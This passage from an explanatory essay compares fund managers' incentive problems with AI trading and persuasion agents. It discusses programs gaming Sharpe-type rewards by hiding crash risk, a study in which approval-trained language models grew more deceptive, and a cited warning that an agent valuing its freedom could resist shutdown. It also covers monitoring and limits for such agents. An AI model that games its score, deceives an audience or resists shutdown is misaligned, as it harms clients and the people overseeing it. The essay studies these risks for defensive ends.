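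Other developers combine several measures. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) proposes a reward that rises with returns and with performance above a benchmark, and falls with downside volatility, which counts only the variation from poor returns. Part of the reward is also divided by the portfolio's beta. In calm years, a program that sold insurance against a distant crash could show little downside volatility and a low beta, both of which would raise its score.

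Short training episodes could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer trains a program on simulated quarters and rewards it for each quarter's Sharpe ratio. A crash with a 5 percent yearly chance occurs in about 1.3 percent of quarters. If selling insurance produces a Sharpe ratio of 3 in a calm quarter and −2 in a crash, the average reward is still about 2.9. The program would learn to sell insurance even though crashes occurred at the correct rate in its training data. Scoring it on one long record would give the crash more weight, though the Sharpe ratio could still favour the insurance fund, as it did in the twenty-year comparison.

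A brief search found no experiment that trained a program on a Sharpe-type reward, allowed it to sell options, and then checked for hidden tail risk. The claim that AI agents would learn this behaviour therefore rests on theory. An experimenter could test it in a simulated market with a known chance of a crash, by training copies of one program, each judged on a track record of a different length, and comparing how many options they sold.

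The closest evidence comes from a program that an options dealer might use to limit its own risk. Chen, Cheng and Hull (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, judged the program on its average loss in the worst cases instead of its Sharpe ratio. When trained on historical prices, the program reduced that loss by 3.1 percent compared with a standard hedging method in tests on 2018–2023 data. It also did better than copies trained in simulated markets. A distinctive tilt in its hedging disappeared when it was trained on a standard model in which prices never jump, so its handling of tail risk depended on its training data. Chen and colleagues caution that the evidence comes from a single test period and that the advantage depended on market conditions.

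## Competing for investors' money and for rank

As in Alder's invented year, a fund company profits from a good record mainly because the record attracts investors' money, so it has reason to care how investors respond to bad results as well as good ones. If they add more money after good results than they withdraw after bad ones, a riskier fund can bring in more fees even when it earns less for its clients.

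### How investors respond to results

Chevalier and Ellison (1997) and Sirri and Tufano (1998) were among the first to document this pattern in American mutual funds. New money increases gently with past returns among poor performers and steeply among the best, a relationship economists call convex.

Suppose the index returns 6 percent and Alder's manager can either match it or gamble. The gamble is equally likely to gain 14 percent or lose 6 percent, so it returns 4 percent on average. The table compares convex flows with proportional flows, in which investors add or withdraw 2.5 percent of assets for each percentage point the fund returns above or below the index.

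| | Match the index | Gamble wins | Gamble loses | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 6% | 14% | −6% | 4% |
| Assets before flows | $530m | $570m | $470m | $520m |
| Convex flows | 0 | +30% | −5% | |
| Assets after convex flows | $530m | $741m | $447m | $594m |
| Proportional flows | 0 | +20% | −30% | |
| Assets after proportional flows | $530m | $684m | $329m | $507m |

With convex flows, the gamble costs existing clients $10 million on average but raises the company's expected yearly fee from $5.30 million to $5.94 million. It would still raise the expected fee if a win attracted only 8 percent more money instead of 30. With proportional flows, the gamble lowers the expected fee to $5.07 million, so the company would rather match the index.

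Ma and colleagues cite research that attributes part of the convexity to how hard it is to learn about funds. An investor who has time to research only a few funds will probably start with those whose results stand out. Flows into funds that are easier to learn about respond more to middling results and less to outstanding ones. Flows into pension funds are less sensitive to performance than flows into mutual funds, so pension fund managers have less to gain from this kind of gamble.

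Not everyone accepts that the curve is convex. *Towards Evology* (Vie, Scholl and colleagues, 2022), a simulation of the mutual fund market, relies on a 2019 study by Ha and Ko that found a linear relationship between flows and returns. If the relationship is linear, investors still chase performance, but the company loses its reason to gamble, as in the proportional rows of the table.

An unpaid program would also gamble if flows were convex and the company scored it on year-end assets, but it would match the index if the company scored it on the return to existing clients. By the replacement test, then, the measure alone can cause this failure.

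### Managers who fall behind

An individual manager's bonus can create a similar incentive. Keith Brown and Laura Starks describe a typical scheme in *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, published in strategy+business. A manager whose return is in the top quarter of similar funds gets a bonus of 100 percent of her salary. Managers in the next quarter get 50 percent, and those below the median get nothing.

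Suppose a manager is 3 percentage points behind the median at mid-year and 6 behind the top quarter. If her relative return in the second half has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, she can expect a bonus of about 15 percent of her salary. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to 29 percent. For a manager who is 3 points above the median and exactly at the edge of the top quarter, the same change lowers the expected bonus from 64 to 57 percent. A manager who is behind can therefore raise her expected bonus by taking more risk, and one who is ahead can raise hers by taking less.

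Brown, Harlow and Starks tested this prediction in 1996 with 334 growth funds from 1980 to 1991, treating each year as a separate tournament. They split the funds into those above and below the median return at mid-year, then compared the volatility of each fund's returns in the second half of the year with that in the first. Funds below the median tended to raise their risk more than those above it, especially in the later years of the sample. Chevalier and Ellison found a similar pattern in how funds changed their risk between September and December.

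In 2001 Jeffrey Busse challenged this result using daily returns. Half a year has about 125 daily returns but only six monthly ones, so daily data measure volatility much more precisely. Busse argued that the apparent tournament came from biases in the monthly figures.

In 2012, Christopher Schwarz offered an explanation for the conflicting results. Sorting funds by their first-half returns also tends to sort them by risk. In a rising market, many of the winners are funds that happened to take unusually high risk. If their risk then drifts back to normal, they seem to have become cautious, although their managers made no such decision. A falling market creates the opposite bias. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that mid-year losers increased their risk.

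The correction supports the tournament hypothesis, but the behaviour varies. According to Ma and colleagues, Kempf and Ruenzi found that mid-year losers raised risk more than winners in large fund families, but less than winners in small ones. Basak, Pavlova and Shapiro showed in theory that a manager gambles only within a limited range of relative performance, and that her gamble may lower the fund's volatility, because she can depart from the benchmark without always needing a more volatile portfolio.

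Huang, Sialm and Zhang found that funds that shifted their risk performed worse, which makes it less likely that their managers were acting on good information about the market. But fund records can't show whether the managers wanted a bonus, new money for the company or a higher rank.

### Rank without prize money

A manager may want a high rank for the money, for her standing with other people or for her own self-image. *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions* (Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes these motives. An experiment can remove some of them while keeping the ranking.

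Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, asked 252 finance professionals to divide money between a safe and a risky asset over eight periods. In the baseline condition, their pay depended on their final wealth. In the ranking condition, they were paid the same way but also saw how they ranked against their peers. In the tournament condition, their rank determined their pay.

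An earlier draft, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel's *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (2016), describes the game in more detail. Each participant started with €90 and had a 20 percent chance of receiving the final amount. In each period the safe asset returned 1.5 percent, while the risky one returned 3.6 percent on average with a standard deviation of 15.9 percent. Participants could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset. In the ranking condition, groups of six saw an anonymous table of everyone's wealth after every period. Since nobody else learned who held which rank, public status could not be the motive.

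Professionals who had fallen behind took significantly more risk when they could see the table than in the baseline condition, even though their pay didn't depend on rank. Paying them by rank had little further effect on how their risk-taking varied with rank.

Kirchler and colleagues repeated the experiment with 432 students, who played for stakes a third as large. The students did not respond to the ranking alone, but when their pay depended on it, they took more risk when they were behind. In the 2016 draft, professionals also cared more than students about winning. The industry may attract competitive people or make people more competitive, but the experiment doesn't show which.

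The extra risk in this game wasn't clearly harmful, because the risky asset also had the higher expected return. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel's follow-up, *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (2020), removed that advantage in an experiment with 805 American finance professionals. A computer randomly assigned each participant a starting rank in a group of six, with wealth ranging from $54 at the top to $31.50 at the bottom. Participants could take $2.25 for certain or a lottery with a 75 percent chance of winning $9 and a 25 percent chance of losing $18, which was also worth $2.25 on average.

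Neighbouring ranks were $4.50 apart, so a player who took the safe payment could not overtake anyone unless someone above lost. Winning the lottery moved a player up two ranks, and losing it moved them down four. Some participants played for themselves, with the wealth the computer had assigned them. Others invested for real clients, who had put in their own money and agreed to cover any losses. Professionals with low ranks took more risk than their peers in both cases. Making the client more visible to them didn't change this.

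In one version, the professionals received flat pay regardless of their clients' results. Rank then seemed to have a weaker effect, though the evidence was tentative. We can't tell from this whether a ranking would lead professionals to gamble just as much if they had no money at stake.

A program scored only on final wealth has no reason to change its strategy when it sees a league table. It would have one if its developer scored it on rank. A language model could react to the table even when rank doesn't affect its score, because it has learned from text by people who care about winning. An experimenter could test this by giving copies of one model the same investment task and showing only some of them a league table that doesn't affect their score.

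### Copying others to protect a reputation

Concern for reputation can also make managers more cautious. Ma and colleagues report Chevalier and Ellison's 1999 finding that younger fund managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after poor performance. The younger managers avoided risks specific to individual shares and tended to follow the crowd, which economists call herding.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained in 1990 why a manager might follow another manager against her own analysis. In a simple version of their model, half the managers are able, but neither clients nor managers know which ones. Able managers see the same evidence, which points to the right decision 80 percent of the time, while the other managers' judgments are no better than coin tosses. Two managers decide in turn whether to buy a share, and clients later see whether each was right. Clients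 who assume that both managers followed their own judgment draw these conclusions about the second one.

| Second manager's result | Probability that she is able |
|---|---|
| Right, along with the first manager | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Wrong, along with the first manager | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Agreeing with another manager improves a manager's reputation, because able managers see the same evidence and so tend to agree. Being wrong alone is especially damaging, because two able managers would have made the same mistake.

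Suppose the first manager buys, but the second has evidence, unknown to her clients, that makes it 60 percent likely that buying is a mistake. Her clients will on average put the chance that she is able at 37 percent if she follows her evidence and at 54 percent if she copies the purchase. So she copies, and her clients get the worse decision. Even if they knew that she always copied, they would learn nothing from her agreement, and their estimate would stay at 50 percent.

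This result depends on able managers making the same mistakes. If they made mistakes independently, clients would judge each manager only by her own result. She would then have an average reputation of 48 percent if she followed her evidence and 42 percent if she copied, so she would not buy.

The model requires an agent that cares about how able it looks, but the agent doesn't need to be paid a bonus. An unpaid program might learn to copy others if its developer scored it by asking judges how competent it seemed. If it were scored on returns, it would follow the better evidence.

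Field evidence supports the link between herding and job security. Some fund companies hire outside firms to manage their funds, and these outside managers face a higher risk of dismissal than in-house managers and herd more. Jiang and Verardo found that herding can hurt shareholders, especially when managers have stronger career concerns.

### Selection without a motive

A preference for risk can spread through a population of agents even if none of them cares about money, rank or reputation. Suppose 1,000 agents have normally distributed returns with the same average, but half have a standard deviation of 5 percent and the other half 15 percent. If an investor keeps the 100 with the highest returns after one year, about 97 of them will come from the more volatile half.

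The investor's cutoff is about 13 percentage points above the average return. A volatile agent has a nearly 20 percent chance of reaching it, which takes a result 0.86 standard deviations above its average. A calm agent needs a result 2.6 standard deviations above its average and has about a 0.5 percent chance. The 100 survivors beat the average by about 21 points in the year they were selected, but their expected return for the next year is no higher than anyone else's. Their chance of falling at least 15 points below the average is about 15 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original population.

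A longer record doesn't help in this example. If the investor ranks agents by their average return over several independent years, both standard deviations shrink in the same proportion, and the volatile half still fills about 97 places. If the volatile agents' expected return were 2 points lower than the others', they would take about 94 places after one year and 63 after 25 years.

The investor could instead dismiss the worst 100 agents and keep the other 900. About 97 of those dismissed would be volatile, so the remaining population would be less volatile on the whole. Whether selection favours volatility therefore depends on whether it rewards the top of the ranking or penalises the bottom. Convex flows mostly reward the top, since a few winners receive a lot of money and the losers keep most of theirs.

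Flows change the population more slowly than outright selection does. Suppose all 1,000 agents run funds of equal size and investment returns are ignored. Each year, the best tenth attract new money worth 30 percent of their assets, while the rest neither gain nor lose money. The volatile half would hold about 51 percent of all assets after one year and 63 percent after ten.

A strategy can also become more or less common in a market without any fund changing its strategy. In Vie and colleagues' basic simulation, profits and investor flows gradually shift wealth among funds with fixed strategies. When funds go bankrupt, the wealthiest fund splits to replace them. Across 500 starting mixes of strategies, value investors, who buy when the price is below their estimate of what the asset is worth, usually held about 70 percent of the wealth after 150 simulated years. But trend followers could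 take over in markets where they started with a large share. Because each strategy's profits depend on what other funds do, selection may favour different strategies in different markets.

Developers and users also select AI agents, by keeping the versions that score best and switching to the models at the top of a ranking. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this might favour less conservative models. When models with different attitudes to risk competed with one another, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest win rate, about 31 percent, while more conservative Gemini and Qwen models won about 8 and 12 percent.

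A user who picked the model with the most wins would therefore have picked a less cautious one. But unlike the volatile agents in the example, GPT-5.4 didn't depend on rare large gains. Its wins against other models were smaller on average than its wins against copies of itself. Its aggressive play seems to have changed how opportunities were divided among the players, so its lead may reflect a real advantage in that setting.

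The normal distribution also leaves out hidden tail risk. Agents that sell insurance against rare crashes could look like part of the calm half for years and still be selected because they earn slightly more.

### Language models trained to win an audience

AI agents can compete for people's approval much as funds compete for investors' money. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, then checked whether the models had become less honest.

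The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, El and Zou used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the prompts, they instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material.

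During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members, each with a short biography, and chose the message each one would prefer. Some of the biographies described film characters. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other also taught it to predict the audience's comments on both messages.

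After training, El and Zou had each model compete against its original version and used GPT-4o to look for problems in the messages. The table shows results for the method that included the comments. A model no better than its original version would win 50 percent of the time.

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate against original | Problem messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
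| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist language in the speeches and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. The rate of problem messages rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across all the problems, models and training methods. In the other two, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell with both training methods.

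The study's headline figures look larger because they are relative changes. It reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent rise in engagement alongside 188.6 percent more disinformation. The social media pair is the only one in which both figures come from the same model and training method. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain in sales produced 5.7 percent more misrepresentation, not 14.0 percent. In Qwen's sales pitches, the rise from 0.9 to 1.3 percent is about four more messages out of 1,024.

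GPT-4o labeled any number that did not appear in the source as disinformation, so a harmless added statistic would count as much as an invented death toll. In one example, the article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model changed the figure to 80. Human reviewers who checked 100 messages mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels but found that it missed several cases of unsafe encouragement.

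El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence rather than by biographies. The trained models still won more often than the originals. On average, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18 percent and populist language by 19 percent, but disinformation in campaign speeches didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 percent. The evidence for an increase is therefore stronger for misrepresentation and populism than for the other problems.

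El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to its win rate with the simulated audience. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although each participant judged about 25 products, so the result is less certain than the published p-value implies. It still indicates that the persuasive gains carry over to people, but it doesn't show that participants would have accepted false claims after checking them. El and Zou note that real users may punish fabrication because they know things the simulated audience doesn't.

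The models had no salary or reputation to protect, so this failure can occur without private gain. The audience's approval determined which messages they learned from, and the instruction to be truthful did not affect the score. A further experiment could train another copy on randomly chosen messages. If that copy became just as deceptive, the cause would be the additional training itself, not competition for approval.

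Competition doesn't always reward harmful conduct. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), language models competed for "karma", a score they accumulated over many rounds. The harmful strategy gained less karma on average than the ethical one, and its gains varied more. The two Gemma models that relied on it most finished ninth and tenth, with average gains of 0.35 and 0.27 times their standard deviation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the top three, the figure was 2.44. Selecting the agents with the most karma would have removed the harmful ones in this case. El and Zou's results may differ because the two environments penalized different things, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

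### Trading agents that choose from a leaderboard

Live trading systems also provide evidence about AI agents and leaderboards. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of agents that their own laboratory had built. In the first, 3,505 agents traded cryptocurrency with users' money for 21 days. In the second, between 500 and 599 agents traded at live prices over the summer of 2026, mostly with simulated money.

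The leaderboard in the second fleet ranked the assets the agents could trade, not the agents themselves. Its nine entries were the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded assets. About 46.5 percent of the agents' new positions were in assets on the leaderboard, compared with 8.9 percent expected if they had picked at random. The agents were therefore like investors choosing among funds, and the result is not evidence of how an agent behaves when it is competing for rank itself.

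Barton and colleagues tested whether the list influenced the agents by comparing the third-biggest gainer, which the list showed, with the fourth, which it did not. The two had very similar market conditions, but agents were 1.75 times as likely to pick the third as the fourth, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06. This is good evidence that the display changed their choices, though randomly varying the length of the list would be a stronger test.

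Like fund investors, the agents favoured recent winners. Assets that had risen sharply in the past hour made up about 2.5 times as large a share of their purchases as of the opportunities available to them. The assets they bought had gained about 1.4 percent over the previous four hours, but their average return over the next four was slightly negative and not clearly different from zero. The list may have steered the agents towards a few conspicuous winners, as the cost of research steers fund investors.

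Agents in the first fleet also crowded into the same trades. On March 1, 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. The agents had no careers to protect, so Scharfstein and Stein's explanation doesn't fit. Shared errors are a more likely cause, since the agents all ran on the same Qwen model, and so is shared information.

Barton and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.018) between an agent's rank in one period and its rank in the next. Agents with identical instructions ended up about $3,500 apart, and starting the same strategy 15 minutes earlier or later could turn a profit into a loss. A user who moved her money to the best recent performer would have been choosing an agent mostly for its luck.

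She might also have taken on more risk than she intended. How much an agent borrowed depended heavily on a risk setting its user chose, and agents did not borrow less in more volatile markets. Agents that followed recent price trends and traded at the highest frequency setting held about 11 percent of positions but had 62 percent of liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because its losses have become too large. Barton and colleagues don't report whether these agents were overrepresented among the short-term winners, which a test of the selection example would need to measure.

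## Which remedies work on an agent that cannot be paid

Clients who distrust a fund manager can try to change what she wants, usually by changing how they pay her. They can also change how they judge her or what she may buy, or hold her employer responsible for the result. Changing her pay works only if she cares about money, so that remedy is the hardest to apply to an AI agent.

### Four repairs to a manager's contract

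Most proposals for reforming managers' pay are meant to make managers share their clients' losses. Foster and Young tried four of them, and none keeps out their unskilled manager, who sells options to imitate a skilled manager's returns until a crash wipes out the fund.

Under a high-water mark, a manager earns a bonus only when the fund rises above its previous peak. The unskilled manager can keep the fund in government bonds and also sell his options. The fund then reaches a new peak, and he earns a bonus, every year until it collapses.

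Clients could instead hold the bonus back for ten years. If the manager of the same $100 million fund, which aims to beat deposits by 10 percent a year, gets 20 percent of the total excess return at the end, his bonus is $43.3 million if the fund survives. Foster and Young give this as the expected bonus, but the fund has only a 38.6 percent chance of surviving, so the expected bonus is $16.7 million. The yearly 2 percent management fee adds about $24 million on average. The total of about $41 million is almost as much as he could expect with yearly bonuses, though he has to wait longer for it. A clawback, which makes a manager return past bonuses after a loss, has a similar effect because he keeps the bonuses only if the fund survives.

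Requiring the manager to invest in his own fund doesn't help much either. The options sell at a fair price, so on average his stake earns what deposits would, and he still collects fees on everyone else's money. A skilled manager's stake would grow to 2.6 times as much, but her fees exceed his in the same proportion, so the requirement leaves their relative rewards unchanged. He might also offset his stake with private trades. The requirement could still deter a manager who dreads losing his savings, but not one who sincerely believes in the strategy.

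Penalties fail because any penalty that deters an unskilled manager also deters a skilled one. Suppose the manager of a $100 million fund must lock up $50 million of his own money for a year, and the clients take it if the fund collapses. The target is again 10 percent above the deposit rate. An unskilled manager has a 10 in 11 chance of earning his fee and a 1 in 11 chance of losing the $50 million, so he takes the job if the fee is more than $5 million. A skilled manager could have made an extra $5 million by investing the locked money herself, so she also needs a fee of more than $5 million.

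### What happens when managers' interests change

The evidence from actual contracts is mixed. In 1971 the US Congress banned mutual fund fees that reward good results without equally penalizing bad ones. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Golec and Starks of funds that had to drop such fees. These funds increased their risk less than other funds did, but their shareholders withdrew large sums, apparently because they preferred the old contract.

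Reputation also affects behaviour in more than one way. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that managers would behave well to protect their standing in the labour market. Ma and colleagues summarize a study by Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele, which found that managers with poor results took less risk when they mainly feared for their jobs and more when they mainly wanted a bonus. Clients may not want either change in risk.

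Managers who own shares in their funds seem to serve clients better. Khorana, Servaes and Wedge found in 2007 that almost half of American fund managers owned such shares, though usually a modest amount. Funds whose managers owned more went on to earn higher risk-adjusted returns. Ma and Tang later found that managers with larger stakes took less risk.

The failures shrink when the manager shares her clients' losses, but this does not show that self-interest caused them. Managers choose how much to invest, and one who expects her fund to do well has a reason to buy more of it. A stake can also prevent a failure that a faulty measure alone is enough to cause. Alder's gamble to attract new investors raised the company's expected yearly fee by $640,000 but cut the fund's average return by 2 percentage points. If the company had $32 million of its own in the fund, the gamble would also cost it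 $640,000 on average, and it would no longer have a reason to gamble.

Co-investment does nothing about mistaken beliefs, since the Canadian advisers already shared their clients' losses.

### Whether a training reward is a kind of pay

An AI agent has no savings to invest and no career to protect. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that incentive pay does not work on it, which leaves two remedies, monitoring the agent and building constraints into it.

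Kolt warns that giving an agent something to lose could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money would have a reason to take its user's, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. He adds that incentives often address the wrong problem. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case may lack competence rather than motivation.

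The counter-argument is that developers already do something close to paying. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, whom Kolt cites, write that a legal penalty can deter a robot only if the robot's algorithm includes the cost of that penalty. Training builds in such consequences by raising or lowering the agent's score. If so, rewards should have the same faults as pay. A score that leaves out part of the task, or stops counting before the losses arrive, will distort behaviour just as pay set that way would.

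| Remedy for a manager | Nearest equivalent in training | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | Reward for a high score | The score may omit part of the task |
| Deferred pay or clawback | Waiting for later results before scoring a decision | The loss may come later still |
| Co-investment | Counting the client's gains and losses in the score | The developer must be able to measure them |
| Penalty | A large deduction for a bad outcome | The outcome may never occur in training |
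| Reputation | Choosing models by their past results | Lucky or risky models may look best |

A reward works by changing an AI agent during training, whereas a bonus works because the manager looks forward to it. Promising the agent points after training will therefore do nothing unless it has learned to respond to such promises.

The other difference favours the developer, who can make the penalty as large as necessary because a program in training can't refuse the job. Foster and Young's penalties fail to separate skilled managers from unskilled ones because a skilled manager can refuse and invest her money elsewhere. Suppose selling options adds 10 points in ten cases out of 11 and loses 100 points in the other, for an average of zero. If the developer deducts another 50 points for a collapse, the average falls to about −4.5, and training will discourage the trade. The deduction doesn't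 affect a program that can earn 10 points without risking a collapse, so penalties can separate good strategies from bad ones in training.

This works only if the collapse happens during training. If a crash has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, a twenty-year price history has an 82 percent chance of not containing one, and the penalty will then have no effect however large it is.

### Looking at positions and actions

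Foster and Young recommend that skilled managers reveal more about their strategies and risks, since clients can't tell them from imitators by returns alone. A client who saw Alder's options in August could learn about the risk before a crash. This remedy doesn't depend on what the manager wants or whether she is honest.

Inspections on random dates can reveal holdings that a year-end list misses. Alder's options were missing from its year-end list, but the fund held them for about half the year. An inspection on one randomly chosen day would therefore have had about a 50 percent chance of finding them, and three inspections about an 88 percent chance. Random dates also make window dressing pointless, because the manager doesn't know when to change the portfolio beforehand.

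A manager may give up the options simply because she fears an inspection. An AI agent may not react to that prospect, but a client who finds the options can still stop the agent, and a developer can use the finding in further training. Kolt makes the related point that monitoring identifies problems without penalizing or preventing them.

AI agents can record every trade automatically, which makes disclosure cheap. Reading the records is expensive, especially if the agent works much faster than its reviewers. Darapaneni and colleagues offer a simple model of how much to review. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected cost per action is

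*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *c* is the cost of reviewing an action, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and *β* measures how much errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The cost is lowest when *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), if that lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a review costs $10 and *β* is 1.5. If an unreviewed action causes $3 of harm on average, the client should leave 78 percent of actions unreviewed. If it causes $8, she should leave only 8 percent unreviewed, and if it causes $10 or more, she should review everything. Nobody has measured these quantities for a working agent, and rare large losses make *h* particularly hard to estimate.

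A second AI agent could do the reviewing. Kolt notes that the reviewer would be open to the same risks as the agent it monitors, and if both run on the same model, they may miss the same errors.

### Longer windows and more measures

Ma and colleagues report that companies base fund managers' bonuses on performance over periods of one quarter to ten years, with an average of three. Three years is too short to reveal most rare crashes, and few clients can wait decades to decide whether to keep a manager.

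Developers can run a trading program through 1,000 simulated years before they deploy it. If a crash has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, those years would contain about 50 crashes. This is an advantage over judging people, but the developer has to know roughly how often crashes happen and how bad they get. A simulation that makes them too rare or too mild would train the program to underestimate them, no matter how many years it covered.

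Using several measures makes it harder to score well by accident, particularly if one of them is the manipulation-proof measure. But the agent must not be able to choose among them. Ma and colleagues cite Mullally and Rossi's finding that funds added comparison indexes with low past returns and dropped those with high ones, which made the funds' own returns look better.

### Limits on what the agent may do

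*Portfolio Performance and Agency* (Dybvig, Farnsworth and Carpenter, 2009) shows that portfolio limits help make incentives work, rather than just being a crude substitute for them.

In the model, a manager can put effort into learning about future prices, and more effort makes her private information more likely to be useful. The client offers her a menu that lists, for each piece of news she might receive, a portfolio strategy and a rule for dividing the proceeds. She picks from the menu after learning the news.

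If the client could see how hard the manager worked, the best contract would pay the manager a fixed proportion of the portfolio. If the client can see the news but not the effort, the best contract adds a share of the return above a benchmark, which gives the manager more to gain from good information. The contract must also restrict her portfolio, or she can cancel the added incentive by taking less risk. Admati and Pfleiderer similarly argue that a manager who earns twice as much per point of return will halve her bet.

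Suppose research would raise a manager's expected gain by half a point, which is worth $5,000 to her at $10,000 a point. If the client doubles the rate, the research is worth $10,000 to her when the contract fixes the size of the bet, but still only $5,000 when she can halve the bet.

When the client can't see the news either, the manager can understate how strong it is and choose a cautious portfolio meant for weaker news, which Dybvig and Farnsworth connect to closet indexing. The best contract therefore pays her extra for acting boldly on strong news.

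The argument assumes a manager who dislikes both risk and effort. An AI agent with no aversion to effort doesn't need limits to keep it working, but limits can still block strategies that a faulty score would reward. A ban on selling options would have stopped Alder's trade, whoever was running the fund. But Foster and Young point out, citing Andrew Lo, that a manager can conceal such a position by reproducing the options' payoff with other trades. A limit on how much the fund could lose in a crash would be harder to avoid than a list of forbidden products.

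### Turning a mandate into code

A human manager can breach her mandate and hope that nobody notices, but software can block the breach before the trade goes through. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OpenPM* with language models that managed a simulated $1 million portfolio of shares in large American companies, without borrowing or betting on price falls.

OpenPM converts a written mandate into numerical limits. "Conservative" means at most 5 percent in each of at most 30 shares, with 10 percent in cash. "Balanced" allows up to 10 percent in each of at most 20 shares, and "aggressive" up to 25 percent in each of at most 10. A language model translates longer descriptions, such as "a cautious retiree", into the same kind of limits. After another model proposes a portfolio, an ordinary program with no discretion adjusts it to fit the limits.

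In the case study, five models built 90 portfolios under the balanced mandate. None of the proposals broke the caps on position size or number of shares, although 24 put exactly 10 percent in their largest holding. The program intervened in 37 cases because the model had proposed more of a stock than the stock's trading volume could support. The models couldn't see these liquidity limits directly. Two weaker models, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o-mini, accounted for 33 of the 37 cases.

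The enforcement therefore made up for missing information rather than disobedience. Cai and colleagues caution that models might comply less readily with tighter mandates. All 90 portfolios also come from a single decision date, so they provide little evidence of how models behave in a falling market or after a run of losses.

Portfolios that obeyed the caps still differed. Average returns over the following two months ranged from 0.1 to 12.5 percent, depending on which model built the portfolio and which had analysed the shares. In a separate test with daily trading, Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o-mini traded more than 40 times the portfolio's value in two months and lost roughly 2 percentage points to costs.

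Enforcement guarantees that the agent follows the written limits, but those limits also leave out much of what a client means by "conservative". Eighteen volatile technology companies at 5 percent each, with 10 percent in cash, would satisfy the conservative caps, but few retirees would call that portfolio cautious. If the translation into limits is uncertain or the client's description contradicts itself, OpenPM flags the problem and applies the balanced limits. A cautious client who expressed herself badly could therefore end up with a position limit twice as high as the conservative one.

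### Duties of the company that deploys the agent

A company that deploys an AI agent cares about money, so the law can influence the company even where it can't influence the agent. Two traditional duties are relevant. The duty of loyalty forbids someone acting for a client from profiting at her expense, at least without her informed consent. The duty of care requires reasonable skill and diligence. These duties correspond roughly to Kolt's distinction between motivation and competence.

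| Kind of failure | Duty that addresses it | What the deployer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Needs private gain | Loyalty | Disclose or give up profits that conflict with the client's interests |
| Recurs under the measure | Care | Check whether the agent can score well by doing things the client would refuse |
| Recurs through selection | Care | Choose agents on evidence that separates skill from luck and hidden risk |
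| Mistaken belief | Care, in part | Test the agent's advice against independent evidence |

In the Schwab case, a duty of loyalty would apply to the company's profit on clients' cash, even though the program that allocated the cash gained nothing. That duty is little help to a client when a deployer honestly scores its agent on the Sharpe ratio and the agent learns to sell insurance against market crashes. The deployer had no conflict of interest, so the client would have to rely on the duty of care and argue that a careful company would have noticed the risk. Both duties apply when the deployer chooses a measure because it brings in fees.

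*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains how US law might enforce such obligations. A company can be liable for negligent selection if it chooses an agent without reasonable checks and someone else is harmed as a result. Picking a trading agent from one quarter's ranking might qualify. The company can be liable for negligent supervision if it fails to monitor the agent properly, which could include not checking which other agents the agent hires. Under vicarious liability, a company is liable for harm its agent causes while doing the company's work, even if the company was careful. These doctrines developed around human agents, and courts have not settled how they apply to AI.

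Negligence rules can fail when a whole profession makes the same mistake, because a court that asks what a reasonable adviser would have done may excuse one who recommended the same expensive funds as everyone else. Strict product liability avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how careful the manufacturer was. But it still requires a defect, and it may be hard to call a model defective for giving the advice that most human experts give.

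Someone also has to decide which company pays. Gabison and Xian note that users often can't detect a fault in a model or change how it works, which is a reason to hold the model's provider liable, but the provider can't foresee every use. They suggest that the parties divide the risk by contract once lawmakers and courts have clarified who is responsible by default.

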